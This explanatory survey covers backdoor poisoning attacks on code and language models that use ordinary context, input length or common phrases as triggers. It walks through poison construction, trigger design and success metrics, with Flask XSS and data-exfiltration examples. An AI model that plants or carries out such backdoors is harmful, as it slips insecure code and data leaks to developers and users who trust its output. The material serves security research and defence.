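# Backdoor poisoning attacks that use context instead of an explicit trigger

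## Training data, poisoning and classic backdoors

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker slips altered examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The resulting model works normally almost all the time but gives a harmful output under a condition the attacker has chosen. In the classic attack, the condition is a marker that somebody has to add to the input, such as an odd phrase in a text or a sticker on a road sign. Other attacks need no marker because an ordinary situation, such as a programmer about to write code that displays a web page, sets off the harmful output.

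*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) calls code models a natural target for poisoning because developers commonly assemble the training data from public repositories, forums and benchmarks that an outsider can partly influence.

### How a model learns to continue code

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in code, fragments such as a bracket or part of a function name. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs through real text, compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters so that this token becomes a little more likely. The quantity that training drives down is the cross-entropy loss,

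$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters. A true next token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so unexpected tokens weigh far more. Nothing in the formula refers to quality or safety. A file with an insecure function call is as good a lesson as a file with a secure one.

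Programmers often want a completion in the middle of a file, and the same objective, next-token prediction, can train a model for that too. *CIDR* (2026) describes a training run on 258,484 documents. For 60% of them, researchers cut a stretch out of the middle and trained the model to rebuild it from the code on both sides. They left the other 40% in ordinary left-to-right order.

Developers usually take a model already pre-trained on a huge general corpus and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained for Pharo, a little-used programming language. One dataset taught the models Pharo's syntax and structure, and a separate fine-tuning set adapted them to realistic completion tasks. The software company Salesforce trained its CodeGen models in similar stages, first on mostly natural-language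 text, then on six programming languages, and then on Python alone. To study poisoning, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, took the six-language CodeGen model and ran the Python stage themselves on data to which they had added poisoned files.

### Public code that nobody reads

Training datasets are too large for human review. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that one model's pre-training corpus has about 10.6 trillion tokens, some of them from raw source files in public repositories. The company Hugging Face offers a ready-made crawl of GitHub, the largest host of public code. Its full version holds 113.7 terabytes from 224 million repositories in 770 languages, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. A reviewer who spent one minute on each repository, without stopping, would need more than 400 years.

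Instead, automatic filters check the code, typically removing duplicates and files without a permissive licence. For the model in *daVinci-LLM* (2026), developers crawled GitHub themselves, kept only repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), and then used a lightweight model to discard low-quality code, which left about 187 billion tokens. Well-written code with one insecure call can pass all of these filters. Star counts are also a weak safeguard, because an attacker can plant code in a public repository and artificially boost its popularity so that data collectors pick it up, as Yan, Arora and colleagues describe in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

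### The classic backdoor, step by step

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has written or altered to change what the model learns. The target is the harmful output the attacker wants, such as a wrong label on an image or an insecure function call in a program. In the classic attack, the poisoned samples also contain an explicit trigger, a marker such as a rare word or a comment, which must later appear in the input for the model to produce the target.

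The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training or fine-tuning set. The standard setting of Aghakhani and colleagues has 160 poisoned files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000, a rate of 0.2%. Attackers have good reason to keep the rate low. Lee and colleagues point out that every poisoned sample takes effort to craft and to place in a public source, and must then survive collection. Many defences also look for statistical anomalies, which become easier to detect as the rate rises.

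The attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a marker that hardly ever occurs in ordinary inputs.
2. The attacker takes some ordinary training examples and inserts the marker in each.
3. In those examples, the attacker replaces the correct output with the target.
4. The victim trains on the mixture. The clean examples teach the model its ordinary task, and the poisoned ones teach it to answer the marker with the target.
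5. Once the model is in use, somebody presents an input that contains the marker, and the model produces the target.

Two aims define success. Write $x$ for an ordinary input, $T(x)$ for the same input with the marker inserted, $y^*$ for the target, and $f_{\text{poi}}$ and $f_{\text{cl}}$ for models trained with and without the poisoned samples. The attacker wants

$$\Pr\left[f_{\text{poi}}(T(x)) = y^*\right] \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(f_{\text{poi}}) \approx r(f_{\text{cl}}),$$

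where $r$ is a model's average loss on unmarked inputs. In words: the target whenever the marker is present, and normal behaviour otherwise. For a model that writes long outputs, it is enough that the output contains $y^*$.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, fold both aims into a single condition. With $r_T$ for the average loss on marked inputs, scored against the target, an attack succeeds if

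$$\max\{r(f_{\text{poi}}),\, r_T(f_{\text{poi}})\} \lesssim r(f_{\text{cl}}).$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant multiple of, as the training set grows". On both marked and unmarked inputs, the poisoned model's error must stay comparable to a clean model's error on ordinary data.

### BadNets

The historical example comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner, and gave the copies false labels. They then retrained the network, once for each of the 90 pairings of true digit and false label. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tested only on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor. On marked images, the network failed to produce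 the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

The researchers had checked that the corner was dark in every unaltered image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. Lee and colleagues likewise require markers in code to be rare in natural programs. An attack without a marker lacks this safeguard against accidental activation.

Gu and colleagues then moved to photographs of American traffic signs. They trained three poisoned networks, each with a different marker the size of a sticky note (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower). The networks labelled more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and a poisoned network labelled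 it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Some of the effect remained after retraining. When the team retrained the later layers of a poisoned network on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on marked ones. A network that had never been poisoned showed a much smaller gap, with 72.7% on ordinary images and 70.2% on marked ones.

In the digit experiments, the attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. Aghakhani and colleagues later used a share of 0.2% on code models, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

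### What the attacker controls

In the 2017 BadNets threat model, Gu and colleagues considered a user who outsources all training to another company or downloads a trained model from a stranger. The attacker could therefore change the training settings or even set the network's parameters by hand, and in some digit runs the team did adjust the settings to make training converge. Wang and colleagues list BadNets among attacks that corrupt only the data, which is a fair description of its main technique but not of everything the threat model allowed.

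Research on poisoned code models usually assumes a weaker attacker, who controls only a small part of the data. The developer chooses the architecture, optimiser and training settings, and does not know which samples are poisoned. Aghakhani and colleagues note that the attacker does not need to know what kind of model the developer is building. The attack only requires that some poisoned files end up in the fine-tuning set.

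The attacker also can't control what the victim later types. This is an obstacle for a classic backdoor, because the marker has to reach the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deliver it from outside, for example in a pull request (a proposed change to somebody else's code). An attack that doesn't use a marker doesn't need this step.

The attack also requires the programmer to accept the insecure suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that programmers vet suggestions only lightly. They cite a study by Perry and colleagues in which participants with a code-suggestion model produced more security vulnerabilities than participants without one.

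### A web page in Flask

A recurring example in this research is the task of filling in a web page template in Flask, a Python framework for building web applications. A typical Flask function receives a visitor's request, fills a template with values such as the visitor's name, and sends back the finished page. It usually fills the template by calling `render_template`. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned a model so that it would instead suggest `jinja2.Template().render()`, which directly calls Jinja2, the template engine that Flask uses. Yan and colleagues use the same pair of calls as their example.

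For an ordinary name, both calls produce the same page. They differ in how they treat characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, `render_template` automatically escapes values in templates whose file names end in .html or a few similar extensions, which means it replaces characters such as `<` and `>` with codes that the browser displays as text. Jinja2 by itself leaves escaping off by default, according to GitHub's *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False*. Calling its `Template` class directly also creates a separate environment, according to Jinja's *API* documentation, so Flask's settings do not carry over.

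In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a visitor's browser to run a script as if it were part of the site. Suppose a page greets visitors with a name taken from the web address. An attacker can send someone a link to that page with a short script in place of the name. If the function that builds the page escapes the value, the visitor sees a strange-looking name. Otherwise, the browser runs the script. An attacker can also store the script on the site, for example in a forum post, so that it runs for everyone who opens the page. According to MITRE's *CWE-79* entry, the most common result is the theft of private information in cookies, including the session data that keeps a user logged in, and the worst is complete compromise of the account. The danger is greater if the visitor administers the site.

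The number 79 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains the catalogue, which has 956 entries in *CWE List Version 5.0*. Cross-site scripting ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it did the year before.

`render_template` is safer than using Jinja2 directly, but it does not escape templates with unusual file extensions, and escaping alone does not protect every position on a page. The security company Semgrep still advises developers in *Prevent XSS for Flask* to ban direct use of Jinja2 and call `render_template` instead. Public code mostly follows this practice. Aghakhani and colleagues found 1,345 files that call `render_template` in one part of their collection, and only seven occurrences of the unsafe Jinja2 call in all 18,310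 repositories.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model produces the target. For an image classifier, this is a simple count. But a code model samples its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe completion one time and an insecure one the next. Researchers therefore generate several outputs per prompt and report attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of k outputs contains the target.

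In an example test, a poisoned model completes five clean prompts three times each. A clean prompt is an ordinary prompt with no inserted trigger, for which an unpoisoned model gives a safe output. Each of the five is a Flask function that stops just before the call that renders the page.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | target | safe | safe |
| B | safe | safe | safe |
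| C | safe | safe | target |
| D | safe | safe | safe |
| E | safe | target | target |

Only prompt A has the target in its first output, so attack@1 is 1 in 5, or 20%. Prompts A and E both have it within their first two outputs, so attack@2 is 40%. Prompt C first has it in its third output, which raises attack@3 to 60%. But only 4 of the 15 outputs, or 27%, contain the target. Attack@k never falls as k grows, and it can be high for a large k even when the model mostly suggests safe code.

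Aghakhani and colleagues set aside 40 files for each vulnerability, cut each one off at the safe call to make a prompt, and generated 50 completions per prompt. One prompt more or less changes the result for a vulnerability by 2.5 percentage points. They repeated the test at three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and reported the highest of the three rates, which somewhat favours the attacker. But they counted only the exact kind of insecure code the attack targeted and ignored other vulnerabilities.

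An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often an unpoisoned model gives the same output. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, on a model that classifies code as vulnerable or not vulnerable, an explicit trigger produced the attacker's label 70.7% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. An unpoisoned model gave the same label on about 57% of those inputs, so poisoning added about 14 percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues tested CodeGen before poisoning it. For a weakness that lets outsiders read files they should not have access to, the model already wrote insecure code in at least one of ten tries for 12.5% of prompts. It never did so for the Flask prompts, where the insecure code is a direct Jinja2 call, so such calls after fine-tuning are hard to attribute to anything but the poisoned files.

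## What counts as an implicit contextual trigger

An implicit contextual trigger is a pattern already found in ordinary inputs, such as a programming task or a topic, that causes a poisoned model to produce the attacker's target output. In the Flask example, the trigger is a function that is about to render a web page.

### From a classic backdoor to a context attack

Yan and colleagues built both kinds of attack from the same code files. For a classic backdoor, they used pairs of samples. One file in each pair keeps the safe call and serves as a contrast sample, a harmless example that teaches the model when not to produce the insecure call. The other file has the insecure call, with an explicit trigger (a comment or a line of code) somewhere before it. For the attack without an explicit trigger, they removed the trigger from the insecure files and left out the safe files. The remaining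 samples are ordinary-looking files with an insecure call, and the code around the call serves as the trigger.

The two changes belong together. With the marker, a pair teaches the model to tell marked files from unmarked ones. Without it, the two files would be identical up to the call, so the model would be trained on the same prompt with both a safe and an insecure answer, and the good samples would work against the attack. The attacker can leave these safe examples out of the poison set but can't remove them from the victim's clean data, which may well include Flask files with the safe call.

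A classic code backdoor also depends on context. Yan and colleagues point out that it needs a relevant task as well as the marker. If $C$ is the set of prompts with the right task and $M$ is the set with the marker, the classic backdoor covers only $C \cap M$, while a context attack covers all of $C$. Removing the marker therefore makes the attack less selective, and the attacker loses control over when it happens.

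TrojanPuzzle, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, lies in between. It keeps part of the target out of the training data, so the model has to copy the missing piece from the prompt. In Yan and colleagues' backdoor version, the attacker adds that piece to the explicit trigger. In the version without an explicit trigger, the piece comes from an import statement that the programmer has written anyway. Aghakhani and colleagues found a suitable import in 98% of the files that render a Flask page. For database queries, only 37% of the relevant files contained the characters the attack needs. The attack can therefore require a much narrower context than the programmer working on a particular task.

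### A formal version

As before, $y^*$ is the target, and $f_{\text{poi}}$ and $f_{\text{cl}}$ are the poisoned and the clean model. The effect of the poison on a single prompt $x$ is the rise in the probability that the output contains the target:

$$\Delta(x) = \Pr\left[y^* \in f_{\text{poi}}(x)\right] - \Pr\left[y^* \in f_{\text{cl}}(x)\right].$$

A class $C$ of prompts is an implicit contextual trigger for $y^*$ if three conditions hold:

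- The average of $\Delta(x)$ over prompts in $C$ is large.
- The average over ordinary prompts outside $C$ is close to zero.
- The prompts in $C$ are just as their users wrote them, with no inserted string.

The conditions for a classic backdoor don't need $C$, because the marker in $T(x)$ determines which inputs get the target. In a context attack, nobody inserts anything, so $T(x) = x$. Without $C$, the first condition would require the target for every input, and the second would require normal behaviour on the same inputs. Restricting the attack to $C$ removes this contradiction, but tests of normal behaviour then have to use prompts from outside $C$.

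The definition sets no minimum size for the rise and leaves the boundary of $C$ vague. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) studied models that write code from English descriptions. They paired unaltered descriptions with insecure code and expected the model to produce the insecure version for any similar description, such as one that describes the same process or calls for the same function. Only experiments can determine how similar a description has to be.

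### Two senses of "poisoning-only"

Researchers use "poisoning-only" or "poison-only" in two senses. The first concerns the attacker's access. Wang and colleagues list three ways to create a backdoor: altering only the training data, altering the data and interfering with training, and changing the model directly. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) calls attacks of the first kind "poison-only", and the name applies even if every poisoned sample has a bright patch in the corner. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) uses "backdoor poisoning attacks" for much the same idea, an attack by someone who can add a few samples but has no direct access to the learning system.

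The other sense refers to the contents of the poison set, which includes bad samples without an explicit trigger but no contrast samples. Yan and colleagues call this setting a poisoning attack.

An attack can meet either condition without meeting the other. A BadNets-style attack through public data meets the condition on access but not the one on the poison set. An early attack on code completion provides an example of the reverse. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) taught models to suggest ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the data because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. They planted files in the training data in one version, and in another they fine-tuned the finished model on the files themselves, as somebody with access to the model's supply chain might do. The files can be the same in both versions, but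 only the version with planted files is an attack through data alone.

In a strict poisoning-only attack, the attacker changes only the data, and the poisoned samples have no explicit trigger and come without contrast samples. Even the basic attack of Schuster and colleagues sometimes does not quite meet this definition. When the target was one attribute of a programming module, they added neutral files that used the module's other attributes, so that the model would keep suggesting those correctly.

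The researchers also built a version that worked only on the files of a chosen developer or project. They inserted a feature shared by those files, such as a company's copyright line at the top of each one, into the bad samples and added good samples without it. In one test, the model's top suggestion was ECB in 73% of cases in the chosen project, up from 0%, and almost never elsewhere. The victim's files already contain the feature, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the input. But the attack also needs the good samples, so it is not poisoning-only in the strict sense.

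### Markers that are absent from the training data

A backdoor attack can use poisoned samples with no visible marker and still require the attacker to add an explicit trigger to new inputs, as in BadNets. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) poisoned an image classifier with correctly labelled pictures that looked to a person like normal members of the target category. Inside the network, each picture's features resembled those of an image from a different category with a small patch on it. The network trained on 100 of these pictures and 800 clean ones of the target category, and never saw the patch itself. Pasting the patch on new images could still reduce accuracy from 98% to 40%, although the patch covered less than 2% of the picture.

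*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar attack on text, but the marker is a phrase that people use anyway. The researchers added 50 poisoned samples to a training set of about 67,000 for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. None of the 50 contained any part of the title "James Bond: No Time to Die", yet the poisoned model labelled 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. With 50 samples that did contain the title, the figure was 100%. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, calls attacks of this type "no-overlap" because the poisoned samples and the trigger have no words in common.

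In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) applied the same idea to the names of people, organisations and fictional characters. They consider an attacker who supplies training data and is paid, for example by a company or a public figure, to make a model favourable to the payer. The attacker doesn't need to write the inputs, because anyone who mentions the name triggers the target behaviour.

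A film title that reviewers write naturally is a narrow kind of implicit contextual trigger if judged only by the inputs. But the attacks differ in their training data. Yan and colleagues put the context itself next to the target in the poisoned samples, while Wallace and colleagues deliberately kept it out. A defender who searched the training set for files about the affected subject would therefore find Yan and colleagues' poison but miss Wallace and colleagues'.

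Some attacks need no marker at any stage but affect only a single input. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, began with one text they wanted a classifier to mislabel. They looked for training sentences with the desired label that the model represented similarly to this text. They then replaced words with synonyms to bring the sentences' representations even closer to that of the chosen text, while keeping the sentences fluent and correctly labelled. A model trained on the result is likely to mislabel the chosen text. This attack does not use context as a trigger, because the attacker picks one text in advance and does not target others like it.

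Three questions separate these attacks: whether the poisoned samples contain a marker, whether the input must contain one, and who supplies it.

| Attack | Marker in the poisoned samples? | Marker needed in the input? | Who supplies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word or patch, as in BadNets | Yes | Yes | The attacker or an accomplice |
| Hidden patch (Saha and colleagues) | No | Yes | The attacker |
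| Hidden name or phrase (Wallace and colleagues; Xue and colleagues) | No | Yes | Anyone who writes about the subject |
| One developer's files (Schuster and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The developer, whose files already have it |
| One chosen text (Gan and colleagues) | No | No | Nobody, but only that text is affected |
| Ordinary context (Yan and colleagues; Cotroneo and colleagues) | No | No | Nobody, because the task is enough |

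The last column matters most to a potential victim. A hidden patch and a hidden phrase have the same answers to the first two questions, but the patch is harmless until the attacker uses it, whereas any customer could write the phrase in a review.

### Ordinary words and lines of code

A marker can also be so common that users write it on their own. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, inserted words such as "completely" and "entirely" into texts as triggers. These triggers are explicit because someone put them into the poisoned samples, but many honest reviewers use the same words.

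An experiment on Flask code shows how hard it can be to separate explicit triggers from implicit contextual ones. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three explicit triggers: a comment, an import line unrelated to web pages, and the line that imports `render_template` from Flask. They gave each poisoned model 40 prompts with the trigger and 40 clean prompts, and counted the prompts for which at least one completion contained the insecure code. The counts below are for the simplest attack they tested, after one pass through the training data.

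| Explicit trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Unrelated import | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Flask import | 32 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

The researchers suggest that models have trouble recognising a line of code as a trigger when it looks like normal programming. That may be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the model gave insecure code for clean prompts just as often when the trigger was an unrelated import as when it was the everyday Flask import. More training reduced this leak. After three passes, the model gave insecure code for 8 clean prompts when trained with the unrelated import and for 5 when trained with the Flask import.

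The label "clean" is also questionable for the Flask import. Nearly every file that calls `render_template` has to import it, so many of the clean prompts probably contained the same line or a similar one. Whether a trigger is explicit depends on the share of ordinary prompts in $C$ that already contain the marker. If the share is close to zero, the attacker must supply the marker, and the trigger is explicit in practice. If it is close to one, $C \cap M$ is almost the same set as $C$, and the attack behaves like a context attack whatever its designer intended. "Completely" falls between these extremes, so its backdoor would occasionally activate by accident.

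### Input length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, regardless of its content. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have no built-in way to track word order, so they also receive information about each token's position, which reveals the input's length. The researchers took texts that already had the right length, gave them the target as their answer, and added them to the training data. In one version, the model produces the target once an input reaches a certain length, in another only within a range of lengths, and in a third only at one exact length.

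With 90 poisoned samples, the attack success rate averaged 91%. An unpoisoned model gave the target label on about 25% of the test inputs, because the label was one of four news categories. The backdoor was supposed to activate only on texts of at least 90 tokens. To find out what the model was reacting to, the team took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. When the positions went up in steps of two instead of one, the rate of target labels rose from 24% to 82%, and in steps of three it reached 100%. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, so the model had learned to respond to the apparent distances between tokens.

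A minimum input length fits the definition of an implicit contextual trigger well, because long inputs are common, the attacker inserts nothing, and a chat can pass the threshold without the user knowing there is one. In a proof of concept by Wen and colleagues, a sufficiently long conversation led the model to produce a command to email the chat history to an outsider. An exact length is much closer to an explicit trigger. Few inputs have it by chance, and the researchers recommend it for an attacker who also writes the input or works with the person who does.

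Clean data that contradicts the poison also affects the two versions differently. After the team added 100 correctly labelled texts that met the length condition, the attack succeeded 78% of the time with the exact length and 95% with the minimum length. In a context attack on a common programming task, every clean file with the safe call contradicts the poison in the same way. Length triggers also have imprecise boundaries, as task and topic triggers presumably do. Inputs one token too long or too short sometimes set off the exact-length version.

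Input length can be an implicit contextual trigger, even though "context" usually suggests a subject or a task, because the definition requires only a pattern that ordinary inputs already have. If a backdoor activates only on long prompts, testing the model with short prompts will never trigger it, even if they cover every topic.

### When the context is everything

A model that writes insecure code everywhere is at the other extreme. $C$ then includes all prompts, so the condition that behaviour stays normal outside $C$ applies to no prompts, and the model is simply a bad one. Yan and colleagues (2024) use the standard term "untargeted" for poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy rather than changing its answers to specific inputs.

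Suppose a poisoned model produces an insecure call for 30% of Flask prompts. If the rate was 1% before poisoning and is still 1% for other web frameworks, the Flask task is an implicit contextual trigger. If the rate is now 30% for every web framework, the trigger is web programming in general. If the unpoisoned model already produced insecure calls for 30% of Flask prompts, the poisoning had no effect on that rate.

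This last case occurred with one of the three weaknesses that Yan and colleagues tested, code that accepts network connections on all of a computer's interfaces and so exposes a service to more outsiders than necessary. Even clean models often wrote one form of this code that is common in tutorials. The researchers therefore had to set their analysis tool to ignore that form, or it would have flagged clean models as poisoned.

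Most experiments measure $\Delta$ far more thoroughly inside $C$ than outside it, so the true extent of the trigger often remains unknown. Aghakhani and colleagues checked normal behaviour by measuring how well the model predicted ordinary Python files and how many of 164 small programming problems it could solve. These general tests would reveal a broken model, but not whether an attack on Flask had also made the model write unsafe template code for another framework.

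### What to call it

Researchers disagree on whether an attack without a marker is a backdoor. Aghakhani and colleagues say it is, defining a backdoor as misbehaviour that appears only for inputs with certain features. They use the term "trigger context" for cases such as any Flask function that renders a template. Schuster and colleagues had used "trigger" in the same way. They wrote that the attacker can't change what the programmer types, so the trigger has to be a place in the code where developers make a security decision anyway.

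Yan and colleagues instead call an attack a backdoor if it has an explicit trigger and poisoning if it does not, though a footnote then, for simplicity, uses "poisoning attack" for both. The 2024 paper by the same lead author treats a backdoor as a special case of poisoning. Cotroneo and colleagues also distinguish their attack from backdoors, because nobody has to inject a trigger phrase, and call it "targeted data poisoning".

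The term "targeted" also has more than one meaning in this literature. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one particular input, while a backdoor affects any input with the patch. By that definition, the attack of Gan and colleagues is targeted poisoning, although its title uses the word "backdoor". Schuster and colleagues call an attack targeted when it is aimed at a particular developer or project.

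A good argument for using "backdoor" broadly is that a model with an implicit contextual trigger behaves normally in most situations and harmfully in one the attacker has chosen, and this pattern makes a backdoor hard to notice. The narrow use is more helpful to a defender deciding what to look for. Many tools try to detect backdoors by trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Yan and colleagues consider this approach inapplicable when there is no explicit trigger, so their scanner searches for the target instead.

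The choice of term also changes how to read a result. In the 2024 experiment by Yan and colleagues, insecure code on a clean prompt counted as a false positive, a sign that the backdoor was activating when it shouldn't. In a context attack, the same output counts as a success. The Flask import test produced insecure code on 13 of 40 clean prompts, which would be false positives under the first reading and an attack success rate of 33% under the second.

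## How a model learns to tie a context to a harmful output

Most of a poisoned Flask file is ordinary code, and the attack depends on the few tokens that differ from the original. The model trains on every token, so it mostly learns the same Flask programming as it would from an unaltered file.

### From a poisoned file to a higher probability

By the time the model reaches the line that renders the page, the file contains plenty of clues about what comes next. It imports something from Flask, a line above the function links it to a web address, and a variable holds part of the visitor's request. In public code, `return render_template` usually follows. The insecure version that Yan and colleagues use opens the template file first, so it begins with the keyword `with` and differs from the safe version at the first token.

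A language model computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the actual next token is $y$, the loss at this position is $-\log p_y$. The slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_v$ is $p_v-1$ if $v=y$ and $p_v$ otherwise. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to this slope.

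Suppose an unpoisoned model gives `with` a probability of 1% at this point. A poisoned file applies an upward push of 0.99 to the score of `with`, while a clean Flask file applies a downward push of only 0.01, so one poisoned file initially offsets 99 clean ones. This advantage shrinks as the probability of `with` rises. At 25%, the upward push is 0.75 and the downward push is 0.25, so three clean files cancel one poisoned file.

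A poisoned model that is given the first token of the target is likely to produce the remaining ones too, and Yan and colleagues base their scanner on this observation. Those tokens appear together in every poisoned file, so each one strongly predicts the next. But `with` also begins a lot of harmless code, so a suggestion that starts this way can still end safely.

### Why the effect reaches unseen files

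The model does not store a separate score for each file. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h(x)$, and in the last layer multiplies this list by a set of weights for each token, so that $z_v=w_v\cdot h(x)$. If a training step of size $\eta$ on a poisoned file $x$ changes only the weights for the token `with`, its score for a different prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta z_v(x')=\eta\,\bigl(1-p_v(x)\bigr)\,h(x)\cdot h(x').$$

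The product $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ is large when the model represents the two texts in similar ways. Two Flask functions can have different names and serve different pages, but similar code tends to follow both, so pre-training tends to make their representations similar. A function that sorts a list has less in common with either. The formula is only a rough approximation, because real training changes every layer and rescales the steps. It still suggests why a context attack has no sharp boundary, since a page function in another web framework would be less similar to a Flask function than a second Flask function is, but more similar than a sorting function.

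In one experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues put entire poisoned files inside docstrings, blocks of explanatory text that Python does not run as code. The poisoned model still suggested the insecure call in working code, about as often as when the poison was working code itself. The researchers moved the whole file because they expected that moving only the insecure call would produce insecure suggestions only in docstrings. If that is right, the model needs to see the call next to its usual surroundings, but those surroundings can be in a part of the file that never runs.

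### A rough count

The two pushes on the score also give a crude estimate of where training would settle. With $n_u$ insecure and $n_s$ safe examples of a context that the model cannot tell apart, the pushes balance when

$$n_u(1-p)=n_s\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{n_u}{n_u+n_s}.$$

The probability of the target then equals its share of the examples. Schuster and colleagues saw something close to this in an early test. Their poisoned model's confidence in its insecure suggestion had been 100%, but when they balanced insecure and safe examples in the poison set, it stayed at around 50%.

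For the Flask attack, Aghakhani and colleagues searched about 40% of their collection, or roughly 246,000 files, and found that 1,345 of them (about 0.55%) call `render_template`. If the clean part of the fine-tuning set has the same share, its 79,840 files would include about 440 safe examples. With the 160 poisoned files added, the insecure call would make up about 27% of the combined examples.

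The same arithmetic applies to the other three tasks they attacked. The last column shows how many times the target already occurred in the whole collection.

| Task | Matching files found | Expected clean examples | Poisoned share | Existing uses of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering a Flask page | 1,345 | 437 | 27% | 7 |
| Loading a YAML configuration file | 862 | 280 | 36% | 87 |
| Querying a database | 249 | 81 | 66% | not reported |
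| Sending a file that a visitor requests | 88 | 29 | 85% | 504 |

These shares are illustrations rather than predictions. The attack worked best for requested files and YAML, and Flask was harder. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the insecure Flask call, which the model had probably hardly ever seen before. Flask also had the most clean examples to contradict the poison, which may be another reason. But if the number of clean examples were the only factor, the attack would have worked better for database queries than for YAML, and it did not. The model's prior experience with the target probably matters as well.

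Another reason for caution is that the 160 poisoned files were only ten different files, each copied 16 times to match the way TrojanPuzzle builds its poison. A model can learn to recognise ten particular files without learning much about Flask in general. If each original counted once, the insecure share would be about 2% instead of 27%. The researchers note that a real attacker might do better with more originals and fewer copies.

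Fine-tuning also starts from a model with strong tendencies and stops after a few passes over the data, possibly long before the opposing updates balance. Sampling settings then change how often the insecure option appears. If the model gives the insecure option a probability of 27% and the secure one 73%, the insecure option would keep its 27% at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the lowest temperature that Aghakhani and colleagues used, it would fall below 1%. Their sampling method also drops the least likely tokens, which would remove the insecure option entirely.

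If every output had an independent 27% chance of containing the target, 96% of prompts would produce it at least once in ten tries. The measured share, averaged over all four tasks, was about 42%. Either the real probability was much lower or the model produced the target often on some prompts and almost never on others.

Aghakhani and colleagues also doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files without adding poison, and the average fell only to about 36%. They argue that large models memorise rare examples, so the absolute number of poisoned files matters more than their share. The result is also compatible with the count, under which the expected Flask share would fall from 27% to 15%, but the chance of at least one insecure output in ten would fall only from 96% to 81%. Attack@10 is too coarse to distinguish the two explanations.

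### Contrast samples

Suppose every insecure file in the training data is a Flask file with an unusual comment at the top. A model can fit these files by learning to write the insecure code in all Flask files, or only in Flask files with the comment. Safe Flask files without the comment contradict the first rule but fit the second, so an attacker who wants a narrow trigger adds them as contrast samples.

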